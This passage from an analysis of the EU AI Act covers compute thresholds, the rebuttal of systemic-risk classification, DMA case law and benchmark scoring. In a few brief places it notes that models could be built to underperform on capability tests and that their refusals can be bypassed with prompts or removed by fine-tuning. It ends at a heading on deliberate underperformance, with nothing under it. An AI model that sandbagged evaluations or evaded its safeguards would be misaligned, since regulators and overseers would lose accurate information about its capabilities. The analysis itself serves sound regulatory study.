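None of the texts identifies an ability that appears at 10^25 FLOP or explains why the threshold is there rather than at 3 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues infer that the legislature probably chose the figure to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting. This fits the estimates, which put GPT-4's compute at about twice the threshold. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported exceeding the threshold, and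 they expected that there were a handful of others.

### Scaling laws and the case for a first filter

The idea that compute can stand in for capability comes from research on scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law of compute:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. If the developer divides the compute sensibly between model size and data, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and 20% more compute lowers it by less than 1%. Later data showed the same general pattern. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly achieved lower loss.

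Heim and Koessler base their defence of compute thresholds on this research but are careful about how much it proves. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each link is imperfect. Small improvements in loss can bring sudden jumps in capability, and on some tasks larger models have done worse than smaller ones. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "only a very crude proxy for risk".

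They still consider training compute the best initial filter, mainly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can help check it without seeing the model's design. Capability tests take more work, and a company could design a model to do badly on them. Regulators use similar rough filters elsewhere. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, without first requiring evidence that a particular platform is harmful.

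Heim and Koessler think a filter should only decide which models deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments should then determine what safeguards a model needs, and a developer should be able to drop precautions that prove unnecessary. They think the Act mostly follows this plan, and they single out the provider's right to contest classification under Article 52(2) as a sensible correction for a crude proxy. Paragraph 39 also fits the plan because it brings in better evidence at the second stage.

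Some of their argument is now out of date. In mid-2024 they described 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP as the range of models "at the frontier", which would have included the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model. If the frontier is the tenfold range below the largest known training run, it now begins at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. They also valued compute as a sign of a developer's resources, but they estimated that a 10^25 FLOP run cost only about $7 million, assuming cheap chip rental. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has since risen by about 49% a year.

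Heim and Koessler also disagreed with the Act about which compute to count. They wanted to count only pre-training compute, because the scaling laws describe pre-training and fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. Recital 111 includes the later stages of training. The broader count looks wiser now that developers put much more compute into those stages, but researchers didn't establish the scaling laws for that total.

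### How the link has weakened

Erben and colleagues report that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities "has weakened" as developers have moved towards longer reasoning at the time of use, synthetic data and training in which models learn from their own attempts. Even before this shift, compute predicted average performance across many tasks better than performance on any particular one, and they do not consider it reliable for individual tasks.

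One example is GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on it. Fine-tuning on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% and added only about 2% to its training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Such small models still lack the flexible reasoning across subjects that larger ones have, so compute remains a better guide to breadth than to any one skill. This is only partly reassuring about systemic risk, because a single skill, such as hacking, can be dangerous.

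The experts still call compute the best available proxy, because the later techniques seem to work only after enough pre-training. They say compute thresholds would become useless if companies kept reusing existing base models and improving them with further training that takes little compute. They had seen "no signs of this occurring" by the time their work ended in June 2025.

OpenAI released GPT-5 two months later. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Most developers had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch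 AI's example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to train further can be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of further training.

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. If it holds, a model that would once have needed 5 × 10^25 FLOP could have the same abilities at 5 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Even a much smaller saving could bring some models under a fixed threshold.

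Comparisons between companies show a similar pattern. Grok 4 is the largest known training run, but it scored 147.4 on an index that combines many benchmarks, while GPT-5, released a month later, scored 150.0, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index's frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the 2.6-point gap equals about two months of progress, and the uncertainty range for Grok 4 reaches almost to 150. The model with the most compute was close to the top but not at it, which is roughly what we would expect if compute is a decent but imperfect proxy for capability. GPT-4.5 fits that proxy less well. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI itself had found the model worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

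Such comparisons need some care because some of the compute figures are estimates. When a developer does not disclose enough, Epoch AI often estimates a model's compute from its benchmark scores, as it did for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so those models cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores. The estimates can also change substantially. Epoch AI's list from 2025 has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its later article puts the model's training cost only slightly below Grok 4's, which implies several times the listed compute.

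A cleaner test uses models whose compute is public. Epoch AI withheld each model's true figure, estimated it from the model's scores, and was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For Llama 3.1 405B, the estimate was 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure 3.8 × 10^25. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure 7.9 × 10^24, so a model below the threshold had scores typical of one above it. An error of that size matters little when models differ in compute by a factor of 50, but it makes compute a poor guide to capability near the threshold. Epoch AI excluded reasoning models because their scores may relate differently to training compute, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

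The link between training compute and capability may partly recover. In September 2025 Epoch AI expected developers to return to larger training runs, because compute for the later stages of training could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year. If they do, compute will again help distinguish the leading models from the rest, but mostly among models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more.

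## What a provider must show to rebut the presumption

The company with the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model used about a fortieth as much compute as the largest known training run, but the law still presumes that its model is among the most advanced. To avoid the additional duties, the company has to convince the Commission under Article 52(2) that the model should not be classified as having systemic risk. It presents its arguments "with its notification", which is due within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, allows reassessment only of designated models, so a provider whose arguments are rejected at notification can contest the decision only in court.

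The provider bears the burden of proof, as the European Commission notes in paragraph 34 of its guidelines, so the Commission can reject a rebuttal simply because it contains too little evidence.

### What goes into the file

Under paragraph 35, a provider should include what it knows at the time of notification about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities. That covers actual benchmark results if the model exists and forecasts if it doesn't. The European Commission suggests basing forecasts on scaling analyses, in which a developer trains several small models with the planned method, measures how their scores rise with compute, and extends the trend to the full-size model. The guidelines do not name benchmarks or specify how far behind the most advanced models a model must be. One of the JRC studies is an attempt to fill this gap.

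The Commission also "strongly" advises providers to describe anything else that may affect the model's capabilities:

- its architecture and number of parameters
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data
- the training techniques
- the types of input and output it handles
- the tools it is expected to use
- its expected context length, meaning how much text it can take in at once

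The Commission can use some of these details to check the rest of the file. For example, it can quickly recalculate a dense model's compute from the number of parameters and training examples. Tools and context length can change what a model achieves after training. A model may do far better at programming if it can run code and read a whole software project than if it can only answer short questions without tools.

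Much of this should take little extra work for providers that already have to document their model's architecture, training process and data for the AI Office. Providers of open-source models may have more to prepare, because they can be exempt from that duty. The forecasts take more work and are also the least reliable part of the file, because the provider benefits if they are low and nobody can check them against a model that does not exist yet. The Commission's main protection is that it can reopen an accepted rebuttal if the information turns out to be wrong. A company that tells investors its next model will rival the leading ones will also find it hard to tell the Commission that it won't.

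The optional items are recommended, and leaving them out is risky. The provider bears the burden of proof, so missing information counts against it, and the Commission can withdraw an acceptance based on "substantially incomplete" information.

### The hearing and the decision

If the Commission plans to reject a provider's arguments, it sends a draft decision letter and lets the provider respond. The provider can also see the Commission's file on the case. Both rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, on good administration. Under paragraph 36 of the guidelines, the Commission gives reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

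Access to the file may not help a provider much. The legal question is how its model compares with other companies' models, and the Commission's best evidence about those probably comes from their confidential notifications. Paragraph 36 protects business secrets, so a provider might learn that its forecasts are close to those for recent leading models without seeing the figures, which would make the comparison hard to dispute.

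The guidelines also do not specify whether a provider can add new evidence when it responds to the draft, but the words "with its notification" suggest that the provider should have submitted its evidence by then.

### Arguing about capability or about risk

The European Commission lets a provider argue either that its model lacks high-impact capabilities (the capability argument) or that the model has them but presents no systemic risk (the risk argument).

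By definition, a systemic risk is "specific to" high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities cannot present one. The provider therefore only has to prove that its model is not among the most advanced, not that it is harmless.

In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise the definition because many kinds of models can cause large-scale manipulation, discrimination and false output. They see no clear reason to call these harms systemic only when the most advanced models cause them. Their criticism is convincing as policy, but under current law the definition helps the provider. A company with a mediocre model and 50 million users could rebut the presumption on capability, and the Commission would then have to designate the model on the basis of its impact instead.

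The argument that a model lacks high-impact capabilities fits the wording of Article 52(2) a little awkwardly. A provider may argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", and the requirement in Article 51(1)(a) is to have high-impact capabilities. On a literal reading, the provider concedes capability and contests only risk. The Commission avoids this result by treating the compute threshold as a requirement that a model can meet without having those capabilities. This reading is sensible, because otherwise the Act would create a presumption about capability but no procedure for rebutting it.

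### Are high-impact capabilities enough?

The risk argument depends on reading the Act to mean that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification. Article 3(65) supports this reading because it also requires that a systemic risk have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale through products built on the model. A model could match the capabilities of the most advanced models without meeting both requirements. Article 52(2) also supports this reading, since it expressly allows for a model that has high-impact capabilities but presents no systemic risk.

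However, Article 51(1) classifies a model as having systemic risk once it has high-impact capabilities, with no separate test of its market impact or spread.

Parts of the guidelines support each reading. In paragraph 27, the European Commission treats classification as automatic once a model meets the condition, and in paragraph 38 it writes that high-impact capabilities "determine" classification. But in paragraph 33 it accepts that models with these capabilities only "typically" present systemic risks and that there may be exceptions. These passages are consistent if high-impact capabilities are enough for classification by default, but a provider can show that its model is an exception.

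High-impact capabilities are necessary for classification as a model with systemic risk only under Article 51(1)(a). The Commission can also designate a model whose *impact* is equivalent, and paragraph 42 confirms that it can do so even after accepting a provider's arguments. So a provider can prove that its model lacks high-impact capabilities and still be subject to the additional duties.

### Why safeguards do not count

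In paragraph 40, the European Commission says that a provider cannot use existing or planned safeguards to argue that a capable model presents no systemic risk. Examples of such safeguards are training the model to refuse questions about weapons and adding filters that block dangerous answers. The Commission reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. The provider can count the safeguards towards its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

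Accepting safeguards as grounds for exclusion would be circular. The provider would be exempt from the duty to mitigate risks because it had already mitigated them, and it would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep the safeguards working. Users can also sometimes bypass a model's refusals with prompts, and anyone who obtains the parameters can remove the refusals through further training.

A provider could argue that Article 52(2) refers to the model's "specific characteristics" and that a trained tendency to refuse is one of them. This argument has some merit for changes to the model itself, but none for a separate filter. It would probably still fail, because nearly every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and exempting them all would leave Article 55 with little to apply to.

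The boundary between mitigations and limits on capability is less clear for training data. Suppose a company removes virology papers from its data so that the model never learns how to make a pathogen more dangerous. This looks like a mitigation when it is part of the risk argument, but the Commission asks for information on data curation as evidence of capability, and a model that never learned virology does lack an ability. The company should present the missing data as evidence of what the model can't do, with test results to support it.

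### What could still succeed as a risk argument

The guidelines give no example of a capable model that presents no systemic risk. The published answers add only that a provider may rely on "other reasons", so any example has to come from the definition.

One possibility is a model with very limited reach. A group of hospitals might commission a model as capable as the leading ones, run it on their own servers and let nobody else build on it. Hacker and colleagues worry that a compute threshold misclassifies such models, which took a lot of computation to train but have little connection to the rest of society. They argue that systemic risk arises largely from these connections, for example when many services depend on one model or when a model becomes part of a large platform. The hospitals' model would have few such connections.

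But limited reach is not enough under the Act. Article 3(65) covers a significant impact due to reach *or* due to foreseeable harm, and a single user of a dangerous model may be able to cause serious harm. The hospitals could also sell access next year. The Commission could then say that restricted access is just another mitigation.

An uneven set of abilities is probably a better basis for rebuttal. A model might match the leading models overall because it is excellent at languages, law and history, but perform poorly in chemistry, biology and coding. These weaknesses are part of the model and do not depend on how the provider sells it. But to prove them, the provider would have to test the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities, which is much of the work that classification would require anyway.

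### "Manifestly" and the TikTok case

When a provider makes the capability argument, the Commission assesses whether its arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption (paragraph 37). The word "manifestly" is not in Article 52, but it is in Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that puts special duties on "gatekeepers", the large platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers.

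The DMA also bases a presumption on numerical thresholds. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it has, among other things, a market value of at least €75 billion, and at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. A company that meets these thresholds can still argue that it is an exception. The table compares the rules.

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52 | Guidelines |
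|---|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" | Yes | Yes | Yes, quoting the Act |
| "Manifestly" | Yes | No | Yes |
| If the arguments are good enough | Market investigation | No classification | Acceptance decision |
| Deadline for the Commission's response | Yes | No | No |

The Commission almost certainly took the wording of its sentence on the burden of proof, in paragraph 34, from the DMA. The sentence closely follows recital 23, including the phrase "the presumption deriving from the fulfilment of the quantitative thresholds". The plural makes sense in the DMA, which has several thresholds, but Article 51(2) of the AI Act has only one.

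The leading case on the DMA standard is *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024), on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number, and ByteDance did not dispute that it met the thresholds. It argued that it was an exception because its EU turnover was low and its market value came mainly from its business in China. The Commission found these arguments too weak to justify a market investigation, and the Court dismissed ByteDance's challenge.

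The Court concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard of proof is high, and rejected ByteDance's argument that it only needed to raise doubts. A company's arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is open to question. But the Court also held that demanding evidence that rebuts the presumption "once and for all" would go beyond the DMA.

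The General Court of the European Union was more generous about the type of evidence, allowing a company to rely on arguments not expressed in figures as long as they relate directly to the presumption. The Court also rejected a reading under which a company could rebut a presumption based on the number of years it had met a threshold only by citing that same number of years, because nobody could ever rebut such a presumption. By the same logic, the Commission could not reject an AI provider's rebuttal simply because the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Recital 23 of the DMA excludes arguments about economic efficiency, and an AI provider that wrote mainly about its model's benefits to European industry would probably fail too.

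ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, an independent adviser whose opinions do not bind the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. According to Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, Biondi kept the General Court's standard but reworded it, requiring arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". He also thought that a company must submit all its evidence with the notification, but that the Commission must open an investigation if the company's arguments meet the standard, even though the DMA says only that it "may".

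Schrepel, who is critical of the DMA, searched 1,061 EU judgments and found the phrase "high degree of plausibility" only in the ByteDance judgment. He contrasts this standard with ordinary competition law, where the authority must prove its case and companies can present new evidence in court. If the guidelines adopt the DMA standard, they will rely on a single judgment that was still under appeal when he wrote.

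Other companies have avoided designation for some of their services under the DMA. The Commission investigated Apple's iMessage and decided not to designate it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* (2026). Microsoft's Edge browser was not designated either, and Opera, a rival browser maker, failed to overturn that outcome in court, according to Stanciuc's *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper* (2026).

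The European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA* reports that Meta, which won the partial annulment in June 2026, had disputed, among other things, how the Commission applied the user thresholds. An AI provider close to 10^25 FLOP can similarly dispute whether it reached the threshold. If it can show that its compute was lower than it first estimated and fell below 10^25 FLOP, the presumption does not apply.

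### Whether the strict standard fits the AI Act

The Commission has some basis for borrowing from the DMA. Article 52(2) of the AI Act and the first part of Article 3(5) of the DMA both use the key phrases "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally". Both laws also use simple numerical thresholds so that the Commission can act quickly, and a low standard of proof would let companies delay it with weak arguments.

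The case against applying the DMA's high standard is stronger. The DMA was already law when the EU legislature wrote the AI Act. The legislature used the DMA's wording on exceptional cases but left out "manifestly", and a court could reasonably conclude that the omission was deliberate. Biondi also called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" "unfortunate". If the Court of Justice agrees with him and gives that word little weight, the high standard depends mostly on "manifestly", which Article 52 does not contain.

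Under the DMA, "manifestly" is part of a screening test. A company that passes gets a full investigation, in which the Commission looks at the evidence more closely. The AI Act has no such stage, so the Commission would be making its final decision with a test designed for deciding whether to investigate. An error would be more serious there, because the provider's next step is a lawsuit.

The facts also differ from TikTok's case. Anyone could count TikTok's user numbers after the fact, and those numbers were closely related to what the law presumed from them. An AI provider often has to argue from forecasts about a model it has not trained, against a presumption that has become less accurate as training runs have grown. Epoch AI counted 33 models that were probably above the threshold by mid-2025, and they cannot all be among the most advanced at any one time. This makes the word "exceptionally"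 look out of date, because if most models above the threshold are ordinary, a provider that says its model is ordinary is not claiming an exception.

The DMA wording may help providers in one respect. Article 52(2) requires arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, and demonstrating something is usually harder than calling its opposite into question. ByteDance used a similar distinction in its appeal. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*, it argued that Article 3(5) contains two tests, a very strict one for companies that want to prove outright that they are exceptions and another for those that only call the presumption into question, and that the General Court had wrongly merged them. If the Commission follows its own paragraph 37, a provider does not have to prove its case conclusively. The Commission would struggle to justify demanding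 more, because it limits its own discretion when it publishes guidelines.

Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject a provider's arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated *and* do not demonstrate the absence of systemic risk. It does not cover arguments that are well substantiated but fall slightly short of demonstrating that absence. The Commission will probably reject them, but the provider could argue in court that the Act did not require the Commission to do so.

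The exact wording will make little difference for most providers. Under any of these standards, a provider should be able to rebut the presumption if its model trails the leaders by a wide margin on every serious test, but not if the model matches them. The wording matters for models a few months behind the frontier, and their providers should expect the Commission to reject their arguments.

### A file for the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model

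Suppose a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Before the main run, it trains three small models with the same method and tests them on general reasoning. The models use 1.2 × 10^22, 1.2 × 10^23 and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and score 36%, 46% and 54% respectively.

The share of wrong answers therefore falls from 64% to 54% to 46%, or by about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute. If the trend continues, the full model will get about 39% wrong and score 61%. The company makes similar forecasts for three other tests and compares them with the published scores of the leading models. All the scores here are invented.

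| Test | Forecast | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 61% | 85–90% |
| Programming | 38% | 75–82% |
| Office work with tools | 30% | 65–74% |
| Translation between EU languages | 88% | 86–89% |

The strongest evidence in this file is the large gap on three of the four tests. Even if the forecast for general reasoning is 10 points too low, the model will still be far behind. The company can show how it made the forecast, and the Commission can check the method. The model's total compute also supports this conclusion, because it is only 20% above the threshold and paragraph 39 makes that distance relevant.

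The weakest part of the company's argument is the assumption that the trend will hold. On that trend, a score of 85% would take about a million times more compute than the company plans to use, yet the largest known training run used only about 40 times more. Most of the leaders' advantage must therefore come from something else, such as better data or more reinforcement learning, and the company could adopt the same methods without using much more compute. A careful official would ask whether the three small models went through all the later stages of training or only pre-training. If they went through only pre-training, the forecast covers the base model's performance but not the finished product's.

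The company can fix this by putting its 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP model through the full planned training, giving it the same tools as the final model, and reporting the results. It should also state how much reinforcement learning it plans. That would make the forecast much more convincing, although it would be awkward for a company that wants to be free to change its plans.

The translation score is harder to deal with because the model matches the leaders on that test, and Article 3(64) does not specify whether one such result is enough to meet the definition. The company can argue that the definition refers to capabilities in general and that its model is behind in most of them. It can add that translation has little to do with the Commission's examples of systemic risk, such as weapons development or loss of control. The argument is reasonable, but by Biondi's standard the score is an easily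 identifiable weakness, and the company should address it openly in the file.

Suppose the company also argues that risk is limited because it plans to sell only to public authorities and to block questions about biology with a filter. The filter does not count because it is a mitigation. The sales plan is somewhat relevant to reach, but the company can change it at any time. If the company includes these points at all, it should keep them separate from its other arguments, so that the Commission doesn't think the company considers its model dangerous enough to need them.

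On balance, this file should succeed if the company tests a fully trained small model, and could well fail without it.

### While the Commission decides

Presenting arguments does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the additional duties apply from the moment the model met the legal condition (paragraph 41), so a provider that waits for the decision before complying is taking a risk. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the provider (paragraph 42).

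Neither the AI Act nor the guidelines set a deadline for the decision. The DMA does, and ByteDance got its decision about nine weeks after it notified the Commission. An AI provider may wait longer, particularly if the Commission asks for more information.

The date of the Commission's decision can greatly affect how long the additional duties apply. Suppose the company notifies the Commission in January, starts training in March and crosses 10^25 FLOP in June. If the Commission accepts its arguments in May, the additional duties apparently never apply. If the Commission accepts them in September, the company had to comply from June to September, even though its model was never among the most advanced. If the Commission rejects them in September, the duties have applied since June and continue to apply.

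A provider that notifies early must rely on forecasts. If it waited until it could test the finished model, it would have better evidence, but it would miss the two-week limit and might already have spent months under the additional duties.

The Commission's rule on late acceptance is open to challenge. The presumption concerns a fact, whether the model has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission accepts that the model lacks them, then arguably the model never met the condition in Article 51(1)(a) and the provider never had the additional duties. This would matter if the Commission wanted to fine a provider for skipping an evaluation while its arguments were pending. The rule has a practical justification, because without it any provider that hoped to rebut the presumption could ignore the duties while waiting for a decision.

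### When an acceptance can end

After the Commission accepts a rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, or if it becomes known that they will. The provider must also do so if it becomes known that the original information was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission can then change its acceptance to a rejection.

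The guidelines do not define "substantially." If the company with the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP model told the Commission that it would use little reinforcement learning and then decided to use a lot, it would clearly have to notify again. It is less clear whether doubling the context length would require a new notification. A detailed file is more persuasive, but it also contains more facts that may later change. A provider needs someone to compare each planned update with what the company told the Commission.

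Progress by other companies should not weaken a provider's rebuttal. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve, so a model that was not among them at notification will fall further behind unless its provider improves it.

A successful rebuttal benefits providers of open-source models most, because they regain their exemptions from some of the basic documentation duties. A company that has signed the safety chapter of the Code and already runs the evaluations for its other models gains less, and may decide it is simpler to accept the classification than to hand over its forecasts and argue about them.

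### Decisions made public so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any decision on a provider's rebuttal, or the official list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires. The list would give at least indirect evidence of successful rebuttals. If a model well above 10^25 FLOP was on the EU market but not on the list, the Commission might have accepted its provider's arguments, though the provider might also have failed to notify the Commission, or the list might be out of date.

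The Commission must give the provider its reasons, but Article 52 does not require it to publish them. Without published decisions, a new provider can't learn which benchmarks the Commission found convincing or how large a gap was enough. It would also struggle to show that the Commission had treated a similar company better. Publication would not create firm precedents, since the General Court of the European Union held in the ByteDance case that the Commission must assess each company individually and that its decisions about others do not bind it. But providers would learn more about the standard from even a short summary, with business secrets removed, than they can from paragraph 37.

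Secrecy also makes it harder for others to object. Opera could challenge the decision on Edge because it knew about it. Even then, one issue in the case was whether the decision affected Opera directly enough for it to sue, according to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026). A competitor or civil society group that suspects the Commission was too lenient with an AI provider may not know there is a decision to challenge.

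## How benchmarks could identify high-impact capabilities

Article 51(1)(a) names "indicators and benchmarks" among the means of judging capability, and a provider that contests its classification should send the Commission its benchmark scores. The guidelines do not name any benchmark, though. The most detailed proposal for filling that gap is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the JRC studies. It proposes running a model on a fixed set of tests, combining the results into one score and comparing that with a reference model's score. The Commission has not adopted this method, so no provider has to use it.

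### Choosing the tests

The proposal starts with a basket of varied benchmarks, since maths tests alone would miss most of what a general-purpose model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues want benchmarks that researchers and developers already use widely, with more than 100 citations as one possible sign. Each should measure general ability or test a skill that the others miss. If providers are to test their own models, they must be able to download every question. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark should cost no more than $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days.

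A benchmark also has to leave room for scores to improve. In the study, a benchmark counts as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

On these criteria, the authors suggest six benchmarks:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, with ten options each.
- GPQA-diamond: questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour.
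- MATH-level-5: the hardest of five levels of mathematics problems.
- HumanEval: short programming exercises.
- SWE-Bench-verified: repairs to real software, cut from 500 tasks to 50 to save money.
- MLE-Bench: machine-learning engineering, in a smaller "lite" version.

SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench test models as agents that use tools to work through a task in many steps. The study's worked example leaves both out, so its published weights and threshold don't cover agentic work, which is now a large part of what developers build their best models to do.

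### From four scores to one

To combine the scores, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical technique. On a chart with one axis for each benchmark and one point for each model, the points form a long, thin cloud because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others. PCA finds the direction in which the cloud is longest, called the first principal component. How far a model lies in that direction serves as a measure of its general capability.

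The idea comes from 2024 work on "observational" scaling laws by Ruan and colleagues, who studied existing models instead of training new ones. Three components explained 97% of the variation in the models' benchmark results, and the resulting measure of capability rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

For their own example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran four benchmarks on 33 models. They subtracted each benchmark's average score and divided by its spread, so that a test with widely scattered results would not dominate, and then calculated the first component. Combined into one formula, these steps give

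S = (2.60 × M) + (3.27 × G) + (2.30 × L) + (1.98 × H) − 5.25

S is the model's score, and M, G, L and H are its results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond, MATH-level-5 and HumanEval, each as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model with average results on all four tests scores 0. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it were closer together, so each point counts for more. After adjusting for this difference in spread, the tests have almost equal weight: 26.4% for MMLU-Pro, 25.1% each for GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and 23.3% for HumanEval.

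PCA therefore adds little to a plain average here. If we rank the 33 models by the mean of their four results, the same nine models score level with or above GPT-4o. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a version with nearly equal weights as a simpler alternative, which a regulator would find much easier to defend in court. PCA is more useful when tests have different scales, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen set of tests. For example, adding three maths tests would pull the first component towards maths.

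The first component explains 69% of the variation between the 33 models, the second 18% and the third 6%. The score uses only the first component, so it leaves out nearly a third of the variation.

### The formula applied to two models

The study uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as its example of a reference model, which sets the threshold at 0.99. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scores

(2.60 × 0.714) + (3.27 × 0.449) + (2.30 × 0.603) + (1.98 × 0.823) − 5.25 ≈ 1.09

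and so passes. The table below, which uses the scores that Hobbhahn and colleagues calculated with unrounded weights, has 1.11 for the same model.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
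| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

Compute and benchmark scores give opposite results for two of these models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is well above the 10^25 FLOP line but scores much lower than GPT-4o, while Qwen2.5-72B is below the line and beats GPT-4o. A regulator that used both tests would need a rule for such conflicts. Under the Act as it stands, Meta would have to rebut the presumption, while Alibaba would have no duty to notify.

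Qwen2.5-72B owes its place to its mathematics score. It trails GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and by almost eight points on HumanEval, but its 13-point lead on MATH-level-5 more than offsets both gaps in the weighted average. Article 3(64) does not settle how to treat such uneven models, so using an average that lets strengths offset weaknesses is as much a legal choice as a statistical one.

### How stable the ranking is

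Hobbhahn and colleagues changed their data in several ways and checked how much the ranking changed. They measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and falls with each pair that swaps places. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.97 means that about eight pairs swapped.

| Change to the data | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random errors of 2.5 percentage points (standard deviation) | 0.97 |
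| Random errors of 5 points | 0.91 |
| Random errors of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, although it calls these tests preliminary. The figures support the claim that the method ranks models in roughly the right order. But the sample runs from Llama 2 to o3-mini, a range so wide that almost any sensible test would rank most pairs correctly.

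A model's classification depends on whether its score is above or below the threshold. With the published weights, random errors of 2.5 points on each test move a model's score by about 0.13 (one standard deviation). GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.05 apart, so these errors could easily reverse their order. A regulator could add a margin around the threshold or repeat the tests for models that score close to it.

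Some of the data are also plainly wrong. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st out of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score may be one of the missing results that the paper filled in with statistical estimates. The paper describes the example as a proof of concept with many known failures, and a regulator would need to collect new data before using any of these numbers.

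### A shortcut for weaker models

Agent benchmarks are expensive, and most models are nowhere near the frontier. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore suggest testing in stages, with cut-offs that they call illustrative:

1. Run MMLU-Pro. A model below 65% does not count as having high-impact capabilities, and testing stops.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where the cut-offs are 40% and 45%.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks and calculate the overall score.

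In the study's sample, testing would stop after MMLU-Pro for 19 of the 33 models, and the shortcut would not remove any of the nine models at or above GPT-4o's score. The wording of the second stage leaves unclear whether a model has to miss one cut-off or both. Llama 3.1 405B misses the GPQA-diamond cut-off with 35.9% but narrowly passes the MATH-level-5 cut-off with 45.2%, so whether Meta would have to pay for the agent tests depends on which rule applies.

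### Deliberate underperformance

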